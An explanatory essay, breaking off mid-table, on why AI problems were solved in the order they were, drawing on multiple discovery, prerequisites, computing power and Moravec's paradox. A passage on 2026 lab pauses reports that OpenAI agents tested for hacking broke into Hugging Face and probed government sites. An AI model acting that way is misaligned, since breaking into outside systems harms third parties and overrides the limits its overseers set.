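# What determines the order in which AI problems are solved

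## The question and how history could answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, following speech or finding a cup in a cluttered kitchen. Researchers have worked on these problems since the 1950s and have solved them at very different times. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, almost eighteen years before any program named the objects in photographs about as accurately as a person. Programs could write passable news articles when robots still struggled to do laundry. Most five-year-olds can say what is in a photograph but few play chess well, so computers did not master these tasks in the order people do. This mismatch is called Moravec's paradox.

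Why were the problems solved in this order? The problems may differ in some way that made the order more or less inevitable. Or the order may have come from decisions and circumstances: what governments and companies paid for, which machines were on sale, how the field split into subfields, and what data researchers had available.

The table lists twelve milestones. A milestone is the first time a system reaches a stated standard on a task, so each row gives the standard as well as the date.

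| Date | Problem | What counted as solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 1994 | Checkers | Chinook, a Canadian program, won the man-machine world title when Marion Tinsley withdrew through illness after six draws |
| May 1997 | Chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ |
| June 1997 | Dictation | Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program on general sale, typed the continuous speech of a user whose voice it had learned |
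| Feb 2011 | Quiz questions | IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* |
| Feb 2015 | Naming objects in photographs | With 1,000 possible labels and five guesses per photograph, a Microsoft program missed 4.94%; a practised human missed 5.1% |
| Mar 2016 | Go | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 |
| Oct 2016 | Transcribing telephone conversations | A Microsoft program got 5.9% of words wrong, the same share as professional transcribers |
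| May 2020 | Fluent text | Readers told short news articles by OpenAI's GPT-3 from human ones 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50% |
| Oct 2020 | Driving a taxi | Waymo opened rides with no human driver to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona |
| Nov 2020 | Predicting a protein's shape | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 out of 100 in a blind contest, where about 90 counted as equal to laboratory measurement |
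| July 2025 | Competition mathematics | Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, gold-medal level, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Not yet | Household chores | A robot would have to finish whole chores, unaided and dependably, in homes new to it |

The last row changed quickly during 2026. In February, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) graded robots on a five-step scale from early research to commercial production. It put tidying a bedroom and folding basic laundry on the middle step, "validated in lab", and cooking simple meals on the lowest.

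In September the Californian company Figure tried its humanoid robot in 30 homes where it had collected no data, and reported success in 56% of attempts. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), success meant putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, folding towels so that the four corners met to within an inch, or making a bed with the pillows and both duvet corners in its top third. A run counted as a failure if the robot only partly succeeded or if a person stepped in for safety. These are company figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer-reviewed.

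Results are similar in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a public contest in simulated houses with a much longer list of chores. The system described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) took second place, completing 41.2% of runs across 100 tasks on the organisers' private test. Its partial-credit score was 0.615 out of 1, compared with 0.260 for the 2025 winner on a shorter list of 50 tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 45.4% for another system, in its developers' own runs on the public version of the test. So "not yet" still seems the right entry, though that may soon change.

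### Order, pace and everyday use

The order in which problems are solved is separate from the pace. If every laboratory had had twice the money since 1956, most of the problems would probably have been solved earlier, but the order might have been the same. A cause affects the order only if it speeds up some problems more than others.

Most of the dates record a first demonstration, and reliable everyday use can come much later. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, treats the long gap between the first speech recognition research and successful products as typical of AI. Robots are now in that gap. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* observes that building a machine that does a task once is much easier than building one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. Over 60% of the robots shipped in the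 first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Slowness can also delay everyday use. The system that He and colleagues describe, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, took an average of more than 400 minutes per task, counting preparation, and its makers reported success on 37% of the simulated chores.

Sometimes a narrow version of a problem reaches daily use while the general version is still being researched. Rivière and Denain report that one company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing inspection. No robot was doing a family's mixed laundry commercially.

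Speech recognition appears in the table twice because its place in the order depends on which of two reasonable standards is used. If the standard is typing what one cooperative user dictates, speech recognition was solved in 1997, long before photo recognition. If the standard is transcribing telephone calls as well as a professional does, it was solved in October 2016, twenty months after photo recognition.

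The comparison between chess and photographs has the same difficulty. In the chess row, a program must beat the best player alive, while in the photograph row it only has to match one practised person. If beating a tournament amateur is enough, chess was arguably solved in 1967, when the MIT program Mac Hack won a tournament game, and the gap between chess and photographs grows from eighteen years to forty-eight.

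### Some basic terms

Computing power, or compute, is the number of calculations available to a program. It grows when chips get faster, when someone buys more of them, or when a program runs for longer. Older writing on AI gives computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. For modern systems, researchers usually count the arithmetic operations that went into making them. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation on decimal numbers.

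A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training sets these weights automatically. They start out more or less random. The program processes an example, such as a photograph of a dog, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this step over a great many examples. For Deep Blue, by contrast, programmers wrote the rules for searching through moves and had grandmasters help them decide what makes a position good.

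A benchmark is a shared set of test problems that researchers use to score and compare their systems. The 1,000-label photograph test in the table and the BEHAVIOR Challenge are both benchmarks.

### The two views

The fixed-order view is best read as the claim that AI problems are solved in roughly the same order whatever people choose to fund or study, provided each problem gets a serious effort. Without that condition the view is false, since a problem that nobody works on stays unsolved.

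The strong form of the view is that every pair of milestones has a fixed order. Twelve milestones make 66 pairs, and in each pair the same milestone would come first in every plausible history. The weak form claims only a partial order, in which some pairs are fixed and others could go either way. A pair can be fixed because the earlier milestone supplies a prerequisite for the later one, meaning a discovery or tool without which nobody can reach it. Some fixed pairs are trivial, since a program obviously had to be able to beat a beginner before it could beat the world champion. The weak form becomes interesting when it identifies fixed pairs that are less obvious.

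The external-factors view is that different funding, machines, institutions and research habits could have produced a different sequence. It also has a bold and a cautious version. The bold version holds that some realistic change in these factors would have reversed the order of most pairs of problems, and the cautious version holds this for at least some pairs that matter. A realistic change must be one that funders and researchers of the time could have made with what they knew, because the view is trivially true if any change is allowed.

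The cautious version is compatible with the weak fixed-order view. The remaining dispute is over which pairs of problems could have been solved in either order, and how large a change it would have taken to reverse them. AlphaGo's victory came seven months before Microsoft's telephone speech recognition result, and one budget decision might have swapped them. The chess result came nearly eighteen years before the photograph result, and reversing those would have taken a much larger change.

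Computing power is hard to classify as either a property of the problems or an external factor. The amount of calculation a problem requires depends on the problem (or at least on the problem and the best known method), but the machines available in a given year depend on industry. If computers get steadily faster in every plausible history, and problems are solved once computers are fast enough for them, then the order is fixed even though progress depends on hardware. Computing power supports the external-factors view only where people could have directed it differently. IBM, for example, built chips for Deep Blue that were useful only for chess.

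In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) made an early argument for studying these causes together and proposed a model that includes hardware, human input and the relations between subfields. He describes several ways that hardware and software interact. Faster machines make existing algorithms perform better and let researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. Better algorithms can also get the same performance out of slower machines, and new software lets researchers use many machines at once.

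Brundage included two kinds of human input, the effort that goes into research and the hand-tuning that a particular system needs before it works. To describe how subfields affect one another, he borrowed an idea from psychology, where some models explain general intelligence as the result of separate abilities strengthening one another. Progress in language might then help or hinder progress in robotics by an amount that one could try to estimate. He did not fit any of this to data, but he noted that a plausible sequence in which tasks become easy to automate would be useful even without dates, which separates the question of order from that of pace.

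The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge provided an example of the interaction he had in mind. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, for 14 of the simulated chores. Astra operated the robot through software tools and averaged 0.639 on the partial-credit score, against 0.108 for the model they had trained on demonstrations of the chores. They picked those 14 tasks because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the comparison overstates its advantage. Still, work on language seems to have brought some household tasks closer to being solved, an effect left out of any model of AI progress that treats language and household tasks as separate races.

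### Five tests

Multiple discovery is the same discovery made independently by two or more people or groups. On the fixed-order view it should be common, because once the prerequisites are in place, several groups will be within reach of the next step. If external factors dominate, more of the big advances should be made by only one laboratory and depend on its particular money or taste. The mathematics row looks like multiple discovery, since two companies announced the same score within days of each other, but the Olympiad's yearly schedule partly explains the timing. Even a genuine multiple discovery shows only that the prerequisites for a step were in place, and the steps before it might have come in another order.

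A more direct test is to measure the delay between when a problem became solvable and when researchers solved it. Suppose that problem A became solvable in 1990 and problem B in 1995, and that researchers solved B in 1997 and A in 2010. B was solved first even though A became solvable first, so the explanation must lie with what people did or failed to do. Short or similar delays would favour the fixed-order view, while long and uneven delays that shrink when a problem becomes fashionable would favour the view that the order depends on what people choose to work on. It is hard to date fairly when a problem became solvable, because a missing idea tends to look obvious once somebody has had it.

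Another test is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. If a program from 1980 does well on modern hardware, inadequate machines were the obstacle, which is consistent with a fixed order set by computing power. If a modern program does well on a computer from 1980, the problem could have been solved then, but people had not found the method. Funding and research habits could therefore have mattered, though the method may have had prerequisites of its own. Real cases are likely to be mixed. Brundage cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace of several domains, in which better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware. His point about experiments complicates the test, since researchers may have needed fast machines to *discover* a program that runs well on a slow one.

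The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of countries or periods with different funding. If the order is fixed, problems should be solved in the same sequence everywhere, though at different dates, whereas if external factors determine the order, it should vary with the money. A rise in total funding is not enough to test this. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. In the following decade, according to the National Research Council, a single MIT project with Defense Department money spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. But the department's research agency was supporting problem solving, language, pattern recognition and theorem proving all at once, so the increase is mostly evidence about the pace of progress. A useful case needs money that moved from one problem to another, or two countries that chose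 differently and did not simply copy each other's results.

The remaining test is whether anyone predicted the order. If the problems themselves determine the order, a careful person should have been able to work out much of it beforehand, and surveys of experts offer some material for checking this. Forecasts of single dates are less informative. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) credits Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook with extending the trend in chess programs' ratings to predict Kasparov's defeat in 1997. This was an impressive forecast, but it covered only one milestone and did not rank chess against problems involving speech or photographs.

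### One history

The main obstacle is that there is only one history, so nobody can rerun the twentieth century with the money for chess research spent on vision instead.

Worse, the problems people remember are the ones researchers chose to work on. Four of the twelve rows are games or quizzes. Chess had a place in AI from the start, partly because Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published two papers on it in 1950. The National Research Council records that IBM kept working on chess and checkers even after an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. Smell recognition has had no famous contest, so hardly anyone could say whether a program has matched people at it, or when. Even the boundaries between subfields reflect what Brundage calls "the cumulative effects of myriad idiosyncratic human decisions". A list of the field's own successes therefore already includes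 the influence of some external factors before any testing begins.

The rows are also not independent. The seven milestones reached from 2015 onwards all relied on neural networks, while the four before them relied mainly on other methods. The late arrival of neural networks that worked well could by itself account for the order of 4 × 7 = 28 of the 66 pairs.

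## Prerequisites and simultaneous discovery

Neural networks that worked well may have been a prerequisite for seven of the twelve milestones. A long enough list of prerequisites would fix the order in which problems are solved. Economists and sociologists made this argument about technology in general long before there was much AI.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) took up Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist, and asked whether the steam-mill had to come second. He thought it did, and that hydroelectric power had to follow steam and nuclear power had to follow electricity. He knew of no empirical studies on this but offered three pieces of suggestive evidence. First, inventors often invent the same thing at about the same time. Second, technology advances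 in small steps, so nobody was trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. Third, he believed many scientists could say in general terms what technology would be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

He saw two constraints behind this evidence. People can build only what they understand and what their industry is able to make. A steam engine requires some knowledge of steam, but also large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit. AI similarly requires both ideas about learning and chips fast enough to run them.

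The small steps suggest that each advance starts from something nearby, but that would be true whatever order the advances came in, so they are weak evidence for a fixed order. Heilbroner's claim was about the broad stages of productive technology, and he conceded that its areas of application reflect social influences. The system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where there was government support and labour was expensive. Chess, dictation and photographs look more like areas of application than stages, so Heilbroner's argument could be right about steam without settling the order of AI milestones.

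His first piece of evidence dates back at least to 1922, when the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. In *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their comment on the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

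Robert Merton, another sociologist, called such cases "multiples" and discoveries with a single discoverer "singletons". In 1961 he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On his account, singletons need special explanation, which is often that other researchers were close behind and dropped the work when they heard the news. This surely happens, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because one can describe any singleton as a multiple that the first publication cut short.

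Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The second condition lends considerable support to the external-factors view, because if two problems both have all their prerequisites, the one that attracts the investigators will probably be solved first.

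The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, make the boldest recent version of this argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. They cite Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed for the telephone on the same day, and Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who each discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, the number zero, currency and standing armies.

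Comparing civilisations is a poor test of order, because two societies can have the same inventions but have acquired them in different sequences. People in the Near East smelted copper more than a thousand years before anyone there could write. In Mesoamerica, writing came roughly a thousand years before metalworking.

### How much multiples prove

Lists of multiples cannot show how common multiples are, because their compilers went looking for them. Better estimates start from a nearly complete record of research, and New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein models in one database, usually before they publish, and more than one team had been working independently on 2.9% of the proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a risk of about 2.5% per project that somebody else will publish first.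 The figure for US patents is far lower, with about 0.02% of successful applications involved in formal disputes over who invented something first.

Kelly gets the opposite impression from the same survey, since about six in ten of the scientists said that others had beaten them to a result at least once. Both readings can be correct, because a 2.5% risk per project adds up to roughly a six in ten chance of being beaten at least once over about forty projects. Simultaneous discoveries also seem to be more common for ideas that researchers know to be important, which probably include most of the ideas that lead to AI milestones.

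But even a high rate of multiples would not show that discoveries are inevitable. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton pooled 1,546 cases and grouped them by number of discoverers. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, which arises when something has many chances to happen and each chance is small. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are more or less interchangeable. But under a Poisson distribution, some possible discoveries would have no discoverer, and no historical list can include those.

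Suppose possible discoveries have an average of one independent discoverer each in some period, and the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution. The share with exactly *k* discoverers is then *e*⁻¹/*k*!. About 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more, which makes them multiples. Multiples are therefore about 42% of the discoveries that somebody makes, even though scientists miss more than a third of what they could have found.

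| Average number of discoverers | Possible discoveries that nobody makes | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |

The rate of multiples in the top row is about the same as in the studies of papers. Ideas differ greatly in how many people they attract, and news of a discovery stops others from repeating it, so this rate doesn't imply that science misses 95% of what is within reach. The rows do show how much higher the rate would have to be to suggest that discoveries are close to inevitable.

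In the same model, heavy competition on every problem makes the order of solutions follow the prerequisites, but uneven competition can reverse it. Suppose problem A becomes solvable ten years before problem B, and each, once solvable, attracts an average of one discoverer per decade, arriving at random. In 37% of histories, A is still unsolved when B becomes solvable. The two then have equal chances of being solved first, so B comes first in about 18% of all histories. If both problems attract five discoverers per decade, B comes first in only 0.3% of histories. If B attracts five and A still attracts one, B comes first in 31%.

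Wars provide some evidence of what happens when groups of scientists lose touch. According to New Things Under the Sun, during the First World War the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans had barely entered. Persi Diaconis of Harvard said in 1990 that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on problems like one that had stumped him for twenty years.

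By contrast, teams isolated by secrecy during the Second World War made the same discovery. According to Kelly, the physicist Spencer Weart found that six such teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all derived the four-factor formula, which physicists used to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. The most likely reason for the contrast is that the nuclear teams all had the same goal. Laboratories pursuing the same goal may well go through the same steps, but that doesn't explain which goal they choose or when they choose it.

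### A partial order

How much prerequisites constrain the whole sequence depends on how they connect.

Suppose six problems form three separate chains of two, where the first problem in each chain must be solved before the second. Programs beat a chess club player before they beat the world champion, take dictation before they transcribe telephone calls, and read handwritten digits before they name the objects in photographs. Without these constraints, the six problems could be solved in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. Each chain rules out half of the remaining orders, because its two problems are reversed in half of them. That leaves 720 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 90 orders that respect every prerequisite. In some of these, programs beat the world chess champion before they can name the objects in photographs, and in others they do so afterwards.

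With two chains of three, the number of possible sequences falls to 20. Only a single chain of six would leave just one.

AI problems share prerequisites, such as faster chips, but a shared prerequisite can delay solutions to a whole group of problems without determining their order. Once neural networks worked well, the seven milestones that relied on them could still have been reached in any of 5,040 orders.

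Barnett and colleagues argue that physical constraints and "unavoidable economic incentives" together fix the course of technology. Incentives could determine which problem in a pair is solved first when prerequisites don't, if people always worked on the most valuable problem within reach. Chess was probably not that problem in 1997. And if the order depends on what each solution is worth to the people paying for it, it can change when those people or their interests change.

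### Backpropagation and reasoning models

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, is probably the best-known multiple discovery in AI. Improving a network requires knowing, for each weight, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the error. Testing each weight separately would take a million runs for a network with a million weights. Backpropagation calculates the effects of all the weights with one run forwards and one backwards. It starts from the error in the output, calculates how much each unit in the last layer contributed, and then uses those results to do the same for the layer before. It uses the chain rule, a seventeenth-century rule of calculus for calculating how a change in one quantity affects others that depend on it.

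Engineers planning flight paths derived the core of backpropagation in about 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published a general version for computer programs in 1970. Paul Werbos developed it again in his 1974 Harvard thesis and later applied it to neural networks. In 1985, David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France each published a version for neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it with a paper the following year.

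Several of these people worked in different fields and didn't know of one another's results, so backpropagation looks like a genuine multiple, a discovery that somebody was going to make. The discoveries were spread over about 26 years, though, much further apart than those of the telephone. That is longer than the gap between the chess and photograph milestones, and the chain rule had been available for nearly three centuries. The cluster in 1985 and 1986 fits Merton's second condition, since interest in neural networks was reviving then. Networks trained this way still took decades more to beat other methods at most tasks.

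The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 followed one another much faster. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, a preview of o1, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own ten weeks later, and Google did so in December. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek published its R1 model with a paper explaining the method. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for o1.

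OpenAI had kept the details of its method secret and hidden the model's raw reasoning, so the speed of the response suggests that several laboratories already had nearly everything they needed. But OpenAI had also announced that it trained the model by rewarding successful reasoning, and that results improved when the model had longer to think. Knowing that something works, and roughly why, saves a rival a lot of wasted effort, so these were not independent discoveries in Ogburn and Thomas's sense.

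Imitation also makes it hard to tell whether prerequisites determine the order in which problems are solved. Once a leading laboratory shows that a problem can be solved, the others turn to it, and soon all of them have solved the same problems in the same order. This would happen even if the leader had chosen the problem arbitrarily.

### The computing power for GPT-4

Barnett and colleagues offer one example from AI. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, only became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, a delay of only about two years. They do not give the calculation, but a rough one is possible.

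Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though OpenAI has never published a figure. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, could in theory do about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and large training runs tend to achieve perhaps a third of the theoretical speed. At that rate, one chip does 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, and 25,000 chips could finish the training in about three months. At $10,000 each, those chips would cost $250 million. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $6.7 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2021, so it was probably already selling enough chips to train GPT-4.

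But no single laboratory had that many. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a machine with 10,000 graphics chips that it had built for OpenAI. If these were V100s, the older chips OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the same job would have taken about eighteen months. The 2020 date therefore assumes that somebody was willing to put hundreds of millions of dollars into one program.

It also assumes the methods of 2022. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests, and training it took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth as much as GPT-4. On the same assumptions, Microsoft's 2020 machine could have done that much computation in three months. An actual attempt would have been harder, because DeepSeek had better data and its engineering techniques suited newer chips. Still, the year a GPT-4-level model became possible depends on which methods one assumes,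 and people had not yet worked out the better ones.

The larger difficulty is that this is only one delay, for a problem many rich companies wanted to solve. For other problems, the delay lasted decades.

### Steering and delay

Luke Drago, the co-founder of another start-up, Workshop Labs, calls the Mechanize position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has settled in advance who will be saved. In his essay *Technocalvinism*, he accepts that most technologies depend on earlier ones, but argues that people can still choose among those within reach. He writes that nothing in principle requires tools for attacking computers to come before tools for defending them. A partial order leaves pairs like this in no fixed order, so people can choose which to develop first.

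Drago's historical examples are mostly about inventions that societies could have used and did not. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. Roman builders made a concrete that nobody managed to reproduce for nearly two thousand years. Other critics of the Mechanize essay point to movable type, which Chinese printers had centuries before Gutenberg but which was awkward for a script with thousands of characters. They argue that small differences in circumstances add up and that technological paths diverge. These cases are evidence against the idea that an invention follows promptly once its prerequisites exist, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can change the order on purpose.

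Drago gives renewable energy as an example. Governments and investors supported wind and solar power for years before they could compete with coal and oil, because they wanted a less harmful substitute. He adds that AI also got ahead of its commercial prospects, with OpenAI starting as a non-profit that wealthy donors funded without expecting a return.

Barnett and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that people who put barriers in its way "will only delay the inevitable". They argue that nuclear power is not a counterexample, because countries that restricted it had other sources of energy, and that human cloning is not one either, because its advantages would take decades to appear. In their view, the real test is a technology that gives quick and overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute, such as nuclear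 weapons.

Drago objects that this claim cannot be falsified, because determinists can say that any technology people successfully hold back was not decisive. They could answer the objection by naming the decisive technologies in advance.

The more important weakness is that a delay can change the order. Suppose A would have arrived in 2030 and B in 2033, and a ban holds A back by five years. Both still arrive, but B now comes first. So the claim that steering only delays technologies supports "roughly the same order" only if the delays are short or affect all technologies equally. The sequence can also matter even if the destination is fixed. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, makes this case with the British Empire. America, India, Canada and Australia were all going to become independent, but they did so in different ways, with lasting consequences.

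In 2026, AI laboratories delayed some of their own work. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

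These pauses show that a laboratory can delay its own work. A pause would reverse the order of two milestones only if it delayed the earlier one by more than the gap between them. Among the eleven milestones reached so far, only two neighbouring pairs are less than two months apart, so a two-week pause would seldom change the order. If a rival keeps working, it may reach the milestone on the original schedule.

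The September pause is more likely to affect the order, because OpenAI gave no end date and singled out tool use. Astra's simulated household chores depended on such tools, so a long restriction, especially if other laboratories adopted it, could slow progress on chores while mathematics research continued. To detect this, researchers would need forecasts from before July 2026 that some tool-using task would be solved before another problem, and the other problem would then have to be solved first. By early October the pause was only a few weeks old.

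## Whether some problems are harder in themselves

In many pairs of AI problems, neither is a prerequisite for the other. One could still be solved first in nearly every plausible history if it is easier for computers. But it is hard to know what makes a problem easy for a computer, because what people find easy is a poor guide.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known statement of this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. In *The Universal Robot* he described how researchers at MIT and Stanford were shocked by the results when they connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned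 did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving developed over about a billion years, and everyone uses them so well that both feel effortless. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on much older skills that are mostly unconscious.

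If he was right, biology strongly influenced the order of AI milestones, and no research budget could have changed it. But he explained why people set a high standard at some tasks, not why those tasks are hard in themselves. Evolution made people very good at seeing, and most of the milestones require a program to match people. Household chores would have been an early success if a robot only had to tidy a room as badly as most people multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads.

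### Erdil's version

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024) reworked Moravec's argument. He thought it was partly right, but that the age of a skill couldn't fully explain how hard it is for computers. Basic communication, for example, is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

He began by asking what evolution could have optimised. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, and storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which take up 750 megabytes at two bits each (Erdil says 400, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion). The brain therefore holds over 100,000 times more information than the genome, so genes cannot specify the strength of every connection. They can specify the brain's layout, its learning rules and some instincts,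 and each person has to learn the rest. In this view, evolution resembles a researcher who designs a neural network and a training method.

Erdil next estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Over the roughly one billion seconds a person lives before age 30, that adds up to 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP of "training". The top of that range is about half the external estimate of GPT-4's training compute. AI systems also learn from much more data than any person encounters. Erdil argued that they would already be superhuman if their algorithms were as good as the brain's, so the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. It clearly doesn't for all tasks, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them.

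Evolution should have produced its best algorithms where it had a long time and strong selection pressure. Seeing and moving are old skills, and animals that did them badly died. Communication is also old, but being good at it brings little advantage when nobody else is. Abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have optimised it much. Erdil concluded that AI should take over a task earlier if evolution did little to optimise people for it and there is far more training data than a person could see in a lifetime.

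The last step gives a way to spot such tasks. When evolution has selected strongly for an ability, people end up roughly alike in it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times more efficient than other people's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil proposed that the larger the gap between the median person and the best after equal training, the sooner AI should automate the task. People tend to treat a large gap as a sign of difficulty, which is why they think of chess as hard and walking as easy.

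This gap is hard to measure in a way that allows comparisons between tasks. One reader objected that Olympic gymnasts move far better than almost anyone else could. Another replied that the fastest marathon takes about two hours and a walker needs about nine, a ratio of only 4.5. Giving an ordinary person 4.5 times as long to think, by contrast, would not let them beat a top chess player. But the second reader measured running by time and chess by wins. Measured by wins, running would look as variable as chess, because an ordinary person would lose every race against the champion. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which applies the idea to American jobs, uses variation in performance as its stand-in for evolutionary optimisation. It separately counts the amount of available data and how much of a job consists of knowledge that people cannot put into words.

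### Checking the prediction

Erdil named four kinds of work that AI should automate early, at least in part:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely.

He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate, and he did not rank the four early kinds.

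Results since then mostly support his forecast. Language models reached gold-medal level in competition mathematics seven months after his essay. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of a university programming contest, though contests leave out much of what a software engineer does. A year later, Figure's robot still failed at chores in unfamiliar homes almost half the time. But the forecast was not very risky, because OpenAI had already shown large gains in mathematics and programming with o1 in September 2024, and image and music generators were already widely used.

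The table of milestones allows a rough test over a longer period. Checkers, chess, quiz questions, Go and competition mathematics are recent skills at which people differ enormously. Dictation, naming objects, transcribing calls, driving and household chores rely on old abilities, and most adults do them competently or can learn to. Pairing each of the first five with each of the second five gives 25 pairs. AI mastered the recent skill first in 18 of them, while chance would give 12 or 13.

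That gives Erdil some support, although other people might sort the tasks differently and he knew nearly all the results when he wrote. In some of the seven exceptions, the gap was large. Programs could name objects in photographs more than a year before they beat a top Go player, and Waymo opened its driverless taxis almost five years before the Olympiad result. Programs could also name objects five years before they could produce fluent text, although vision evolved long before language.

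### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox properly. A test would need to sample from all tasks and measure how hard each is for people and for computers. AI researchers study a narrow sample. They ignore many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, because programmers solve these every day without comment. They also mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, because there is hardly any progress to report.

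The tasks that get attention are those that are easy for people but hard for computers, or the reverse. People can play football easily but computers struggle to, so researchers know that it is possible and want to find out how. Companies make money from web search because computers can easily do it and people find it hard.

Suppose there are 400 tasks, and difficulty for people is a fairly good guide to difficulty for computers.

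| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 150 tasks, such as judging brightness | 50 tasks, such as playing football |
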